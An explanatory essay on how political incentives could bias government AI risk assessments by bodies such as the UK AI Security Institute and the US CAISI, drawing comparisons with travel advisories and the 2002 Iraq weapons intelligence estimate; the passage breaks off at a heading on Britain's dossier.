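# How political incentives could bias government AI risk assessments

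## What government AI evaluators do and where politics can enter

A government AI evaluator is a state body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and reports on the dangers it finds. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable available at a given time. Both answer to ministers in governments that want trade deals, good relations with allies and a strong national AI industry.

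Those other aims tempt governments to politicise assessments, which means shaping their subject, content, wording or publication to suit a policy or an interest. A government may understate the risks of a product from an ally or a favoured domestic company, and overstate those of a product from a rival. The problem is older than AI, and researchers and official inquiries have looked for it in travel advice, intelligence estimates, food safety warnings and budget forecasts.

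### How an evaluation works

Most evaluations start with a voluntary agreement between the evaluator and the model's developer. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (NIST, 2024) announced the first American agreements, which gave the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators need no permission to test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

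*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the procedure at Britain's AI Security Institute. Before staff receive a model, they design the experiments and draft the report, including the kind of headline statements they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers have time to criticise the plan. This is a form of pre-commitment, in which evaluators fix the tests and the scoring method before anyone sees results.

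Testing then proceeds in up to three tiers. The lightest uses automated tests, many of them benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models). A second language model often grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Running these tests takes a few days, and checking and reporting bring the total to one or two weeks. If the results look worrying, staff spend another week or two on the second tier, adjusting prompts and tools by hand and devising new attacks. In the heaviest tier, which can last several weeks, specialists probe the model and researchers may run an "uplift study", which compares how well people perform a task with the model versus with existing tools such as internet search. A score means little alone, so at every tier staff compare it with the scores of people or other models.

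On 1 December 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment of how well OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and it cautioned that the results do not describe the model as the public uses it. The National Cyber Security Centre, a different British body, then told organisations to reassess their resilience. Companies also receive such results as private feedback and may use them to change a model before release.

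### Two institutes inside two ministries

Both institutes date from the first days of November 2023. Britain's grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced that April and that Rishi Sunak's government made permanent at the end of an international summit on AI safety. Ministers set out its role in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which says that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and that it would not label any system safe.

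The American institute had no regulatory power either. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it while in Britain for the same summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would test models and write technical guidance that regulators elsewhere in government could use.

Neither government put its institute beyond the reach of political leaders. The British one is a research organisation within the science ministry. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), presented the American one as a step taken at President Biden's direction. The British institute called itself "an independent evaluator" in a February 2024 account of its methods (AI Safety Institute, 2024). But its founding paper promises evaluations "independent of commercial pressures",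 which means independence from companies and leaves open whether the institute is independent of the government.

### Judging a risk and deciding what to do about it

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from disputes over chemicals in the 1970s, when American agencies fought bitterly over substances such as asbestos, saccharin and formaldehyde. Congress asked whether the scientists who estimated the dangers should work apart from the officials who wrote the rules. The National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

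Its committee distinguished risk assessment, which is judging how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, which is deciding what to do once the risk has been assessed. Cost, law and politics have a proper place in risk management. The committee divided assessment into four steps: determining whether a chemical causes a given illness, estimating how the chance of illness rises with the dose, estimating how much of the chemical people encounter, and describing the overall risk with its uncertainties.

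An AI evaluation covers only part of a risk assessment, and the rest requires judgement. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a network, but they find it much harder to say how many criminals will use it, against whom, and with what damage. The AI Security Institute accepted in 2024 that it could not turn test results into risk assessments without detailed modelling of the paths to harm.

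The Red Book committee had found the same gap in assessments of chemicals. When scientists have data only on high doses, for example, they must choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses, and the data may not show which model is right. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and accepted that they involve value judgments. It therefore asked agencies to write down their standard choices in advance, explain the basis for each choice in a written assessment, and submit major assessments to independent scientific review.

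The committee did not recommend moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It saw no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and it feared that separated scientists would be less responsive to regulators' needs. It based this judgement on four American agencies that regulated health hazards, and admitted that predictions about reorganisation were "unavoidably judgmental". Its main concern was sparse data, which reorganisation would not fix.

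### Six points of entry

Politics can enter an AI evaluation at six points: choosing the subject, choosing tests and comparisons, weighing the evidence, wording the summary, publishing, and controlling staff and money.

The choice of which models to test matters because no evaluator can test everything. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute picked models by their estimated risk, using rough signs such as the computing power used in training and how widely people could get access. A government could bias this choice without changing any test results. If it mainly tests a rival country's models, every report may be accurate, but together they will make the rival's products look uniquely dangerous. CAISI's current duties cover both American and "adversary" systems, but include searching only the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. The duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing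 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, also include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so the same staff have both a testing job and an advocacy job.

Tests and comparisons leave room for less visible influence. Evaluators usually cap the computing power that a model may use on a task. Raising the cap changes the measured capability, and even how fast the whole field appears to advance, according to British research summarized in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. If they spent three weeks carefully prompting a foreign model and three days on a domestic one, the scores would differ even if the models were equally capable.

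Someone must then weigh conflicting evidence. In its early work, the British institute found that language models could sometimes guide a novice through a harmful task better than a web search could, but that they were often wrong and so might leave a novice worse off. An official who wanted to make the risk look larger or smaller could do so without inventing any evidence, by emphasizing either the guidance or the errors.

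The wording of a summary can misrepresent a careful assessment. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given access to the network. It added that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. Someone summarizing this could drop the qualifications and write "AI can hack companies on its own", or make the same evidence sound reassuring by leading with the other simulation, in which the model got stuck.

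Publication decisions are the hardest part of the process for outsiders to judge. The British institute has said that it aims to publish only "a select portion" of its results and that it keeps the details of its methods confidential. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. There are good reasons to withhold some of this information, including trade secrets and the danger of teaching attackers. But the same reasons can be used to justify selective publication, which means releasing some completed assessments and withholding others for reasons other than their quality. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the same year CAISI lost control over the publication of its own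 work.

Control of staff and money can affect all the other points where politics can enter. The U.S. Commerce Secretary chose the American institute's first director, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The British government promised its institute annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute continued to show a need for it. Such arrangements are normal for public bodies and don't prove interference, but they mean that a director who publishes something the government dislikes knows the same government will decide next year's budget.

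Pre-commitment helps reduce political bias in the choice of tests, the weighing of evidence and the wording of findings, but doesn't eliminate it. For example, AISI leaves final prompts and settings out of its advance plans because staff can tune them only after they receive the model. Pre-commitment also doesn't limit which models a government examines, which reports it releases or whom it employs.

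### The same risk, two different warnings

A little arithmetic shows how a political cost can change a warning while leaving the estimate of the risk untouched. Suppose an official warns whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost of warning:

probability × harm > cost of warning

Suppose a product could cause 100 units of harm, and an official counts a warning as 5 units of harm because a false one would cause alarm and lost business. The official should warn when the probability of the harm is above 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. Now suppose the product comes from an ally, and a warning would also damage relations by 10 units. The warning now counts as 15 units of harm, so the threshold rises to 15%. If a product has a 10% chance of causing the harm, the official will warn about it if it comes from a rival but not if it comes from the ally.

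The threshold can also fall. If warning about a rival gives the government a gain of 3, perhaps by helping a domestic competitor, the net loss from warning is only 2, and the official will warn at any risk above 2%.

The official in this example may be honest about the 10%. Weighing the damage to an alliance is risk management, which a government may be entitled to do. But the public is misled if it sees only whether the government issued a warning and takes that for a risk assessment. Travellers or customers who hear nothing about the ally conclude that the danger is low. A government that followed the Red Book would publish the 10% in both cases and explain separately why it acted in only one.

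Outsiders cannot see an official's threshold for issuing a warning, but they can look for signs of it by comparing warnings with the harm that follows. For example, if the true risks from allies and from rivals are both spread evenly between 0 and 30%, and the thresholds are 15% for allies and 5% for rivals, then the warned cases range from 15 to 30% for allies and from 5 to 30% for rivals. Harm would follow in 22.5% of the warned cases among allies and 17.5% among rivals. Among cases without a warning, the figures would be 7.5% and 2.5%. A higher threshold for allies would thus produce higher rates of later harm among them, both with and without warnings. Researchers can also check whether allies receive fewer warnings than rivals at the same level of harm.

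This test can mislead. If most rivals carry a risk just above 5% and most allies a risk near 25%, warned allies will suffer more harm even if the same fair threshold applies to both. The comparison therefore works best with cases close to the threshold, which are hard to identify. A successful warning also prevents some of the harm that would have justified it. AI evaluations are especially hard to test this way because they usually report what a model can do, without predicting a rate of harm that could be checked against a later count.

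### What a distorted warning is worth

The threshold example concerns the official's decision, but readers also have to work out what they can still learn from a warning when they know politics may have shaped it.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 products are unsafe. An honest but imperfect evaluator warns about 90% of the unsafe products and mistakenly warns about 10% of the 700 safe ones, so it issues 270 correct warnings and 70 false ones. A reader who sees a warning can conclude that the product has a 79% chance of being unsafe (270 ÷ 340), up from 30%.

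Suppose a second evaluator catches the same 270 unsafe products but also warns on 60% of the safe ones, because its government gains from alarm. It issues 420 false warnings, so a warning raises the chance that a product is unsafe to only 39% (270 ÷ 690). A third evaluator protects the producers. It warns on only 30% of unsafe products and, like the honest one, on 10% of safe ones.

| Evaluator | Warnings on 300 unsafe products | Warnings on 700 safe products | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
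|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 270 | 70 | 79% | 5% |
| Gains from alarm | 270 | 420 | 39% | 10% |
| Protects producers | 90 | 70 | 56% | 25% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. The honest evaluator's silence is strongly reassuring, but the protective evaluator's silence barely changes a reader's starting estimate of 30%. Readers who do not know about the bias will take an alarmist's warning to mean a probability of 79% when it means 39%.

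Suspicion alone makes an honest evaluator's warnings less convincing. If readers think an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to gain from alarm, its warning raises their estimate of the chance of danger to only about 52%, even if it is honest. An honest evaluator can regain the lost credibility only by giving readers some way to tell which kind it is, for example by publishing its tests in advance or letting another body repeat them.

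## Travel advisories: do governments warn less about their friends?

Travel advice is easier for outsiders to check than most official warnings, because several governments publish advice on the same countries and some also count the citizens who later come to harm there. If governments go easy on their allies, the bias should show up in those records.

A travel advisory is a foreign ministry's public advice to its own citizens about the dangers of visiting a country. Braun and Oswald (2025), in *TRAVELWARN-Crawler*, date the first modern example to 1914, when the US State Department cautioned Americans at the outbreak of the First World War. The department began a regular system in 1978, aimed at first at airlines and travel companies, according to O'Connell, in *Is it safe to go there?*

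### How the State Department writes an advisory

The U.S. State Department's *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens* (2012), a chapter of its staff manual, sets out the steps for issuing a travel warning, though it predates the current scale of advisory levels. An embassy that learns of a threat reports it to Washington, where officials judge whether the threat is credible and specific, and whether people could avoid it by taking precautions. Either the embassy or another part of the department can ask for a warning. The Bureau of Consular Affairs, which looks after Americans abroad, coordinates the draft, using information from the bureaus for diplomatic security, counterterrorism and intelligence.

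A senior official in the regional bureau that manages relations with the country must then clear the draft, as must the offices of the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs and the Under Secretary for Management. When bureaus disagree, one of the two under secretaries usually decides. The diplomats with the most to lose from offending a foreign government can therefore object to a warning before the public sees it.

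The manual also contains some protection against this. After an official review in 2003, the department decided to check its travel information for political statements and to let the head of Consular Affairs settle the final wording. Embassy staff may not negotiate the text with the host government, and they need Washington's agreement before telling it that a warning is coming.

Since January 2018 the department has given each country one of four levels:

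- Level 1: exercise normal precautions
- Level 2: exercise increased caution
- Level 3: reconsider travel
- Level 4: do not travel

In March 2026, O'Connell counted 30 countries at Level 3 and 21 at Level 4. Officials review advisories at the two lower levels every 12 months and those at the two higher levels every six months, according to Islands' *How Accurate Are US State Department Travel Advisories?* Letters beside each level show the reasons for it, such as U for civil unrest and H for health.

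US travel advisory levels mix risk assessment with risk management. Russia is at Level 4 partly because the US government has little ability to help Americans there, which matters to a traveller but is different from the chance of being attacked. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell how much reflects danger and how much reflects the government's ability to help.

### What a warning costs

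In *The Responsibility to Responsibilize* (2007), the political scientist Oded Löwenheim argues that travel warnings shift responsibility for safety from the state to the traveller. Citizens who ignore official advice and then get into trouble have less reason to blame the foreign ministry. This gives officials a motive to overstate risk everywhere, including in friendly countries, because a missed attack will embarrass them more than a false alarm.

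Travel warnings do most of their economic harm to the country they cover. Britain and the Scandinavian countries advised against travel to The Gambia after a coup there in 1994. Tourism made up a tenth of the Gambian economy and supplied nearly 15% of its jobs. *Travel Advice or Trade Embargo?* (1996), by Richard Sharpley, Julia Sharpley and John Adams, examines the consequences. According to the summary in Babey's *The Politics of Travel Advisories* (2019), the advice severely damaged the tourist industry and also hurt market traders and transport workers, although the country had stayed mostly calm. The three researchers compared such advice to an unofficial trade embargo. However, their evidence concerns the effects of the advice, not whether it was politically motivated, and the coup gave Britain an ordinary reason to be cautious.

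Travel advisories do much of their damage through insurance. In January 2017, after President Yahya Jammeh refused to give up power, Britain warned against "all but essential travel" to The Gambia. Skift (2017) reported that this put the country effectively out of bounds to tourists because most insurers would not cover them. Although British advice doesn't forbid travel, it works almost like a ban.

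Governments lobby each other over travel advice because tourism brings in so much money. Egypt earned $18 billion from it in 2025. In March 2026, after the State Department told Americans to leave during the war with Iran, the Egyptian foreign ministry said it had contacted friendly governments to persuade them not to change their advice on Egypt, according to The New Arab's *Egypt fumes over hits to tourism by US 'Depart Now' warning*. This is good evidence that allies apply pressure, but not that it works.

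### American warnings and American deaths, 2009 to 2016

One way to test official advice is to compare warnings with deaths. *Why does the US still have a Level 1 travel advisory warning* (Cornell and Haghani, 2025) cites an analysis of US warnings from 2009 to 2016 that found only a weak correlation between the two. Islands attributes a similar finding to a study in the *Journal of Tourism Research*, probably *Travel Warnings Versus Actual Travel Danger* (Beshay, 2017). But Greenleigh (2017), who worked at the data company data.world, found a stronger link for the same years and published the data and code.

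Greenleigh counted the warnings that the State Department issued for each country between October 2009 and June 2016, excluding those about natural disasters. The department also recorded 1,356 deaths of American civilians abroad by homicide, execution or terrorism, half of them in Mexico. Because far more Americans visit Mexico than anywhere else, Greenleigh divided the number of American deaths in each country by the number of American visitors. He left out countries with fewer than 100,000 American visitors over the period.

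The State Department tended to warn more about places where Americans were more likely to be killed, but the link was moderate. The correlation between the death rate and the number of warnings was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in the death rate therefore account for about 31% of the variation in the number of warnings (0.56 squared), and most of it has some other explanation.

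There were large exceptions in both directions. Only four of the ten countries with the highest death rates (Pakistan, the Philippines, Nigeria and Mexico) were among the 25 that received the most warnings. Belize, Guyana and Guatemala had relatively high death rates and no warnings at all. Israel, Turkey and Saudi Arabia had low death rates and many warnings. All three were American security partners, so favouritism towards friends should have led to fewer warnings.

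Several features of the data could produce such exceptions without any political bias. The manual requires officials to update every warning at least every six months, so a country under a constant warning would receive about 13 in this period even if nothing there changed. Mexico's 28 warnings may partly reflect frequent revisions. The department also issues warnings when it closes or shrinks an embassy, regardless of the murder rate. Greenleigh divided deaths by the number of travellers, but the deaths include Americans living abroad, which makes countries with many American residents look more dangerous to visit.

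A low death rate may also mean that a warning worked. Dividing deaths by the number of travellers accounts for people who stayed at home, but not for those who went and took more care, or for timid travellers staying away while experienced ones went. Greenleigh checked whether travel fell in the six months after a warning. It fell by 34% for Egypt and 15% for Thailand, but rose by more than 10% for Ukraine, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. For the other 11 countries examined, it changed by less than 10%. Most warnings therefore seem not to have kept many Americans away, although seasonal changes in travel can distort a comparison of one half-year with the next.

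None of this evidence directly shows whether governments warn less about their friends. Greenleigh did not sort countries by alliance, and left the relationship between warnings, foreign aid and trade for others to study.

### Does friendship lower the level?

Ryan Larsen's doctoral dissertation, *A World of Warning* (2016), looked at the question more directly. It compared archived US warnings with how the United States viewed each country and found that the two were related. Larsen later told O'Connell that the United States often understated the danger of visiting close allies, but did not often overstate the danger of visiting countries it had poor relations with.

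That lopsided result fits the threshold example in the previous section, provided that the government gains nothing in particular from warning about an adversary. But the finding depends on a reader's judgement of how countries were portrayed and how dangerous they were, so it is weaker evidence than a count that others could repeat.

Babey tried to measure the same bias in Canadian advice. In January 2019 he recorded every Canadian advisory that mentioned terrorism and compared its level with the country's score on the Global Terrorism Index, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines attacks, deaths, injuries and property damage. If the two did not match, he looked for another danger that might explain the level, such as crime, disease or a border conflict. If he found none, he considered how close the country's relations with Canada were.

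Most of the advice matched the risk. Every country that Canada told its citizens to avoid entirely ranked high on the index. So did every country where it advised against non-essential travel, except Eritrea and Mauritania. Border tensions explained the warning for Eritrea. Mauritania had almost no terrorism, yet Canada's advisory named terrorism as the reason to stay away. Canada's trade with Mauritania was tiny and its political ties weak, so Babey attributed the warning to error.

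Babey reached a different conclusion about the United States, which ranked 20th in the world on the index with a score of 6.07. Mali ranked 22nd with 6.02, but Canada told its citizens to avoid all travel to Mali and to take only normal precautions in the United States. Babey concluded that Canada had kept the American advisory level low to protect its trade and security ties.

The comparison with Mali is misleading because the index measures total harm. The United States had about 17 times as many people as Mali, so a similar total meant a much smaller risk per person. Babey's method also largely assumes the motive, because it treats an unexplained advisory level as political if the country matters to Canada and as a mistake otherwise. A mistake about the United States would therefore look political. Canada did put Britain, another close ally, at the second level because of terrorism.

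Babey's better evidence is Canada's response to Hurricane Irma in September 2017. Canada warned against travel to several Caribbean states but issued no regional warning for the southern United States, which the storm also hit hard. This is a single case, and Canada did warn about storms in Hawaii and on the Gulf Coast the following year, though it withdrew both warnings within a day. Babey called for a wider study with more measures of risk. He also reported that a government spokesperson admitted Canada used no formula to set its advisory levels, so they could reflect either mistakes or favouritism.

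The strongest evidence that alliances affect State Department judgements comes from its human rights reports, not its travel advisories. In *Watchdog or Lapdog?* (2010), the economists Nancy Qian and David Yanagizawa studied the department's reports on allies and adversaries during the Cold War. They used changes in the membership of the United Nations Security Council to measure changes in allies' strategic value. A seat makes an ally more valuable to Washington, but there is little reason to expect it to change how the ally treats its own citizens. They found that the department under-reported violations by allies when their strategic value was higher, and that six national newspapers also covered those abuses less.

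This design addresses the main weakness of Babey's. Friendly countries may really be safer than unfriendly ones, so simply comparing them proves little. Following the same country as its political value changes removes much of that difference. The result may not apply to travel advice, because understating a danger there can kill the government's own citizens, and their families will ask why nobody warned them.

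### The governments' reply

The US and Australian governments deny that politics influences their travel advice. ShareAmerica's *What are travel advisories and how does the U.S. develop them?*, published by the State Department, says that advisories are based on safety and security conditions, not political or economic considerations. Australia's foreign ministry has said that "commercial or political considerations" do not influence its advice. The ministry relies on reports from its diplomats, assessments by Australia's domestic security service, and intelligence from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes alliance.

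If security evidence alone determined travel advisory levels, governments that share intelligence should often agree. Braun and Oswald collected archived advice from the United States, Britain and Australia between 2014 and 2024 and converted it to a single four-level scale. They then paired updates that two governments had issued about the same country within 15 days of each other.

| Governments | Paired updates | Same level |
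|---|---|---|
| United States and Australia | 890 | 48.5% |
| United States and Britain | 2,533 | 33.1% |
| Britain and Australia | 5,299 | 29.3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the conversion, because British advice does not clearly separate the two lowest levels and Braun and Oswald put the ambiguous cases at Level 2. A country that the United States placed at Level 1 could count as a disagreement even if both governments thought it safe. American and Australian advisories don't have this problem, and they still disagreed more than half the time.

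Two honest governments can read the same intelligence and set different thresholds for a warning, so the disagreement does not show political bias. It does show that the evidence leaves officials a good deal of choice. Their archive could support a stronger test of bias, by tracking whether a country's advisory level changes when its relations with one of the three governments change and its relations with the other two do not.

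### Advice about the United States and Japan in 2025

In 2025 America's allies had to decide how strongly to warn travellers about the United States. Which?'s *Is it safe to travel to the USA?* (2025) described travellers' worries about reports of tourists detained at the border, including a British woman held for almost three weeks after a visa mix-up. Australia added warnings about safety and strict entry rules but kept the United States at Level 1, the same level as Japan and Denmark. Cornell and Haghani argued in June 2025 that this decision was political, because a higher level could cause diplomatic friction.

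They offered no internal document or official's account to support this. Australia had also put Britain and France, both friendly countries, at Level 2, so friendship alone cannot explain the American rating. Governments also normally change an advisory's text without changing its level. In Braun and Oswald's data, only 8.4% of Australian updates and about 4% of British ones came with a new level. Still, a small addition to the text offends an ally less than a higher level does, and travellers are more likely to miss it.

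Many travellers decided for themselves whether to visit the United States. Cornell and Haghani reported that overseas visits in March 2025 were 11.6% lower than a year earlier, with falls of 28% from Germany and 18% from Britain. These figures exaggerate the decline because Easter fell in March in 2024 and in April in 2025.

China's advice about Japan that autumn was much more openly political. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force in support of an ally. A week later China's foreign ministry advised citizens to avoid travelling to Japan, citing her remarks and risks to Chinese people there. Within days Beijing had also stopped imports of Japanese seafood.

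Japanese arrival figures show that visits from mainland China were about 45% lower in December 2025, and about 60% lower in January 2026, than in the same months a year earlier. The January figure overstates the fall because the Lunar New Year holiday came in January in 2025 but in February in 2026. Chinese airlines were also offering free refunds on flights to Japan, so the advice was not the only cause. The ministry itself named the political dispute, so the motive does not have to be inferred from a mismatch between the advice and crime or terrorism figures.

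### The "no double standard" rule

The United States has a safeguard against a different kind of unfairness, in which officials know about a danger and the public does not. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. American authorities had known of a threat to a Pan Am flight, and the US embassy in Moscow had posted a notice about it for staff, but nobody had told ordinary passengers.

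Congress responded with the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990. It forbids officials from telling only selected travellers about a threat to civil aviation, unless the threat applies only to them. The State Department then extended the principle to other dangers and called it the "no double standard" policy. If an embassy warns its staff about a threat that could also affect private American citizens, it must seek approval to give the public the same or similar information.

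The rule makes it harder for a government to please an ally by reassuring tourists while privately warning its own diplomats. Outsiders can also show that the rule was broken more easily than they can show that an advisory level is too low, because a leaked staff notice with no public equivalent is evidence of a breach.

The rule applies only once information spreads beyond the people who need it to investigate or counter the threat, so an embassy can comply without warning anyone by keeping the information within that group. The manual tells staff to do this while Washington evaluates a threat. Officials cannot publish classified details unless the department obtains an unclassified version. The rule also does not govern how officials weigh the evidence, which of the four levels they choose or how strongly they word the advice.

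Under a similar rule for AI, a government that told its own staff to stop using a model for safety reasons would have to give the public the same warning. The rule would not help if officials decided not to test the model or kept a worrying result among the few people who had produced it.

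## Intelligence estimates: Iraq's weapons in 2002 and the reforms that followed

Researchers who study travel advice mostly have to guess at officials' motives, but after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators could question the officials themselves. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 30,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 200 people. Two other official inquiries examined the same intelligence failure, and all three concluded that nobody had forced analysts to change their judgements. Some scholars and senators think the inquiries defined pressure too narrowly.

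### How agencies write an estimate and record dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question of national security. Senior officials, members of Congress or military commanders can request one. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, sets out the questions and oversees a draft. Specialists from each agency then meet to debate the text, outside experts usually review it, and the heads of the agencies approve it.

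In 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, had the final say over the text of intelligence estimates. The other agency heads could not outvote the director, but any agency that disagreed could explain its view in a footnote or a separate box. Readers could then see who disagreed and why. This matters most when the dissenters know the subject best, because a phrase such as "most agencies" gives a specialist agency no more weight than any other.

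An estimate typically takes three to six months. The one on Iraq took less than three weeks.

### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, with Congress about to debate a war, four Democratic senators, not the White House, requested a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. Officials assembled a draft from existing papers, circulated it on 23 September and held one day-long meeting two days later. The agency heads approved the assessment by 1 October. Officials skipped the outside review, and the National Intelligence Council's vice chairman later told Senate staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

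The White House released the main judgements in July 2003. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces them and highlights the words missing from the version first released to the public. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use them. They also stated that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. They expected it to have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, and most of them believed it had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme around December 1998, when UN inspectors left.

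After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission*. Because an honest assessment can also be wrong, the Senate committee asked whether the evidence available in 2002 had justified the conclusions. It found that most of the major conclusions overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. For example, most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant whom American agencies had never been able to question directly.

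Some of the exaggeration entered in the summary. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the summary's flat statement that Iraq "has" such weapons could have reflected the body of the estimate more accurately. A State Department analyst said that the agencies had failed to coordinate the summary properly, which mattered because many readers read only the summary.

### The aluminium tubes

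The sharpest dispute was over why Iraq tried to buy at least 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes in 2001. Foreign authorities seized an early shipment. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for small artillery rockets.

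The CIA relied partly on the resemblance between Iraq's aluminum tubes and parts of a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. The measurements in the Senate report show why the comparison was misleading.

| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Tubes Iraq declared for rockets in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
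| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | a different aluminium alloy |

The tubes matched the rocket in every measurement but matched the centrifuge only in inside diameter. The comparison chart in the estimate left out the rocket tubes and gave Zippe's rotors a wall up to 2.8 mm thick. Energy analysts had contacted Zippe, who told them that the walls were never thicker than 1 mm. The Energy analysts accepted that Iraq could in principle adapt the tubes, though one analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". They calculated that Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

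The CIA did little to test its view against this criticism. It hired contractors to study the tubes, gave them its own material, and received their supportive report a day later. The contractors never discussed the evidence with the Energy Department. The agency also had a tube spun at high speed without consulting the department's experts. When asked why, a CIA analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

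This looks like an agency defending its own theory, and the dates suggest that politics did not create it. The CIA was already calling the tubes suitable for centrifuges in June 2001, before the 11 September attacks and more than a year before the White House began its public campaign for war.

The estimate recorded the disagreement. The Energy Department judged that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges but that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme anyway. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that view of the tubes, and wrote that the evidence did not add up to a "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.

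The wording still made the doubters look like a small minority. Four of the agencies analysed intelligence from every kind of source, and they split two against two over the tubes. The drafters could write "most agencies" only by counting two others, one that mainly intercepted communications and one that mainly interpreted satellite images. Before the war, UN nuclear inspectors visited the Iraqi rocket plant and found 13,000 finished rockets made from tubes of the same alloy.

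### What the public read

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agency heads approved the secret estimate, the government published the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). A committee of senior White House, Pentagon, State Department and CIA officials had asked for such a white paper in May. Staff reused the estimate's main judgements in it, with changes.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
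|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department named as doubting the nuclear use | "Some" specialists doubt it |
| Small drones | Air Force disagrees that their main purpose is germ warfare | "Most analysts" believe they are probably for germ warfare |
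| Nuclear programme | State Department's dissent set out at length | "Most analysts" believe Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Biological attack | List of delivery methods | Same list, with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added |

The white paper's main judgements also left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many parts of Iraq's programmes. A similar sentence appeared only later in the paper, which attributed the missing information to Iraqi concealment. All these changes made the danger look larger or more certain. A similar mismatch between a report and the public statement about it appears in US evaluations of Chinese AI models.

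Officials gave the Senate committee innocent explanations. The officer in charge had told the drafter to avoid "we" because nobody yet knew which agency would sign the paper. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject had expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Officials also said that they never published disagreements between agencies, because Iraq might learn that a rocket programme was a believable cover story. That worry was reasonable, but the practice left readers unaware that the doubters were the government's own experts on centrifuges and, in the case of the drones, on aircraft. The committee concluded that the paper had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

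The CIA also held back its view that Iraq was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future unless Saddam feared for his regime, and released it only after committee members pressed for it. Nearly two years later, most of the estimate was still secret. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that campaigns for open records, asked for a copy and received 93 pages, of which 14 had any text.

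### Britain's dossier and the 45-minute claim

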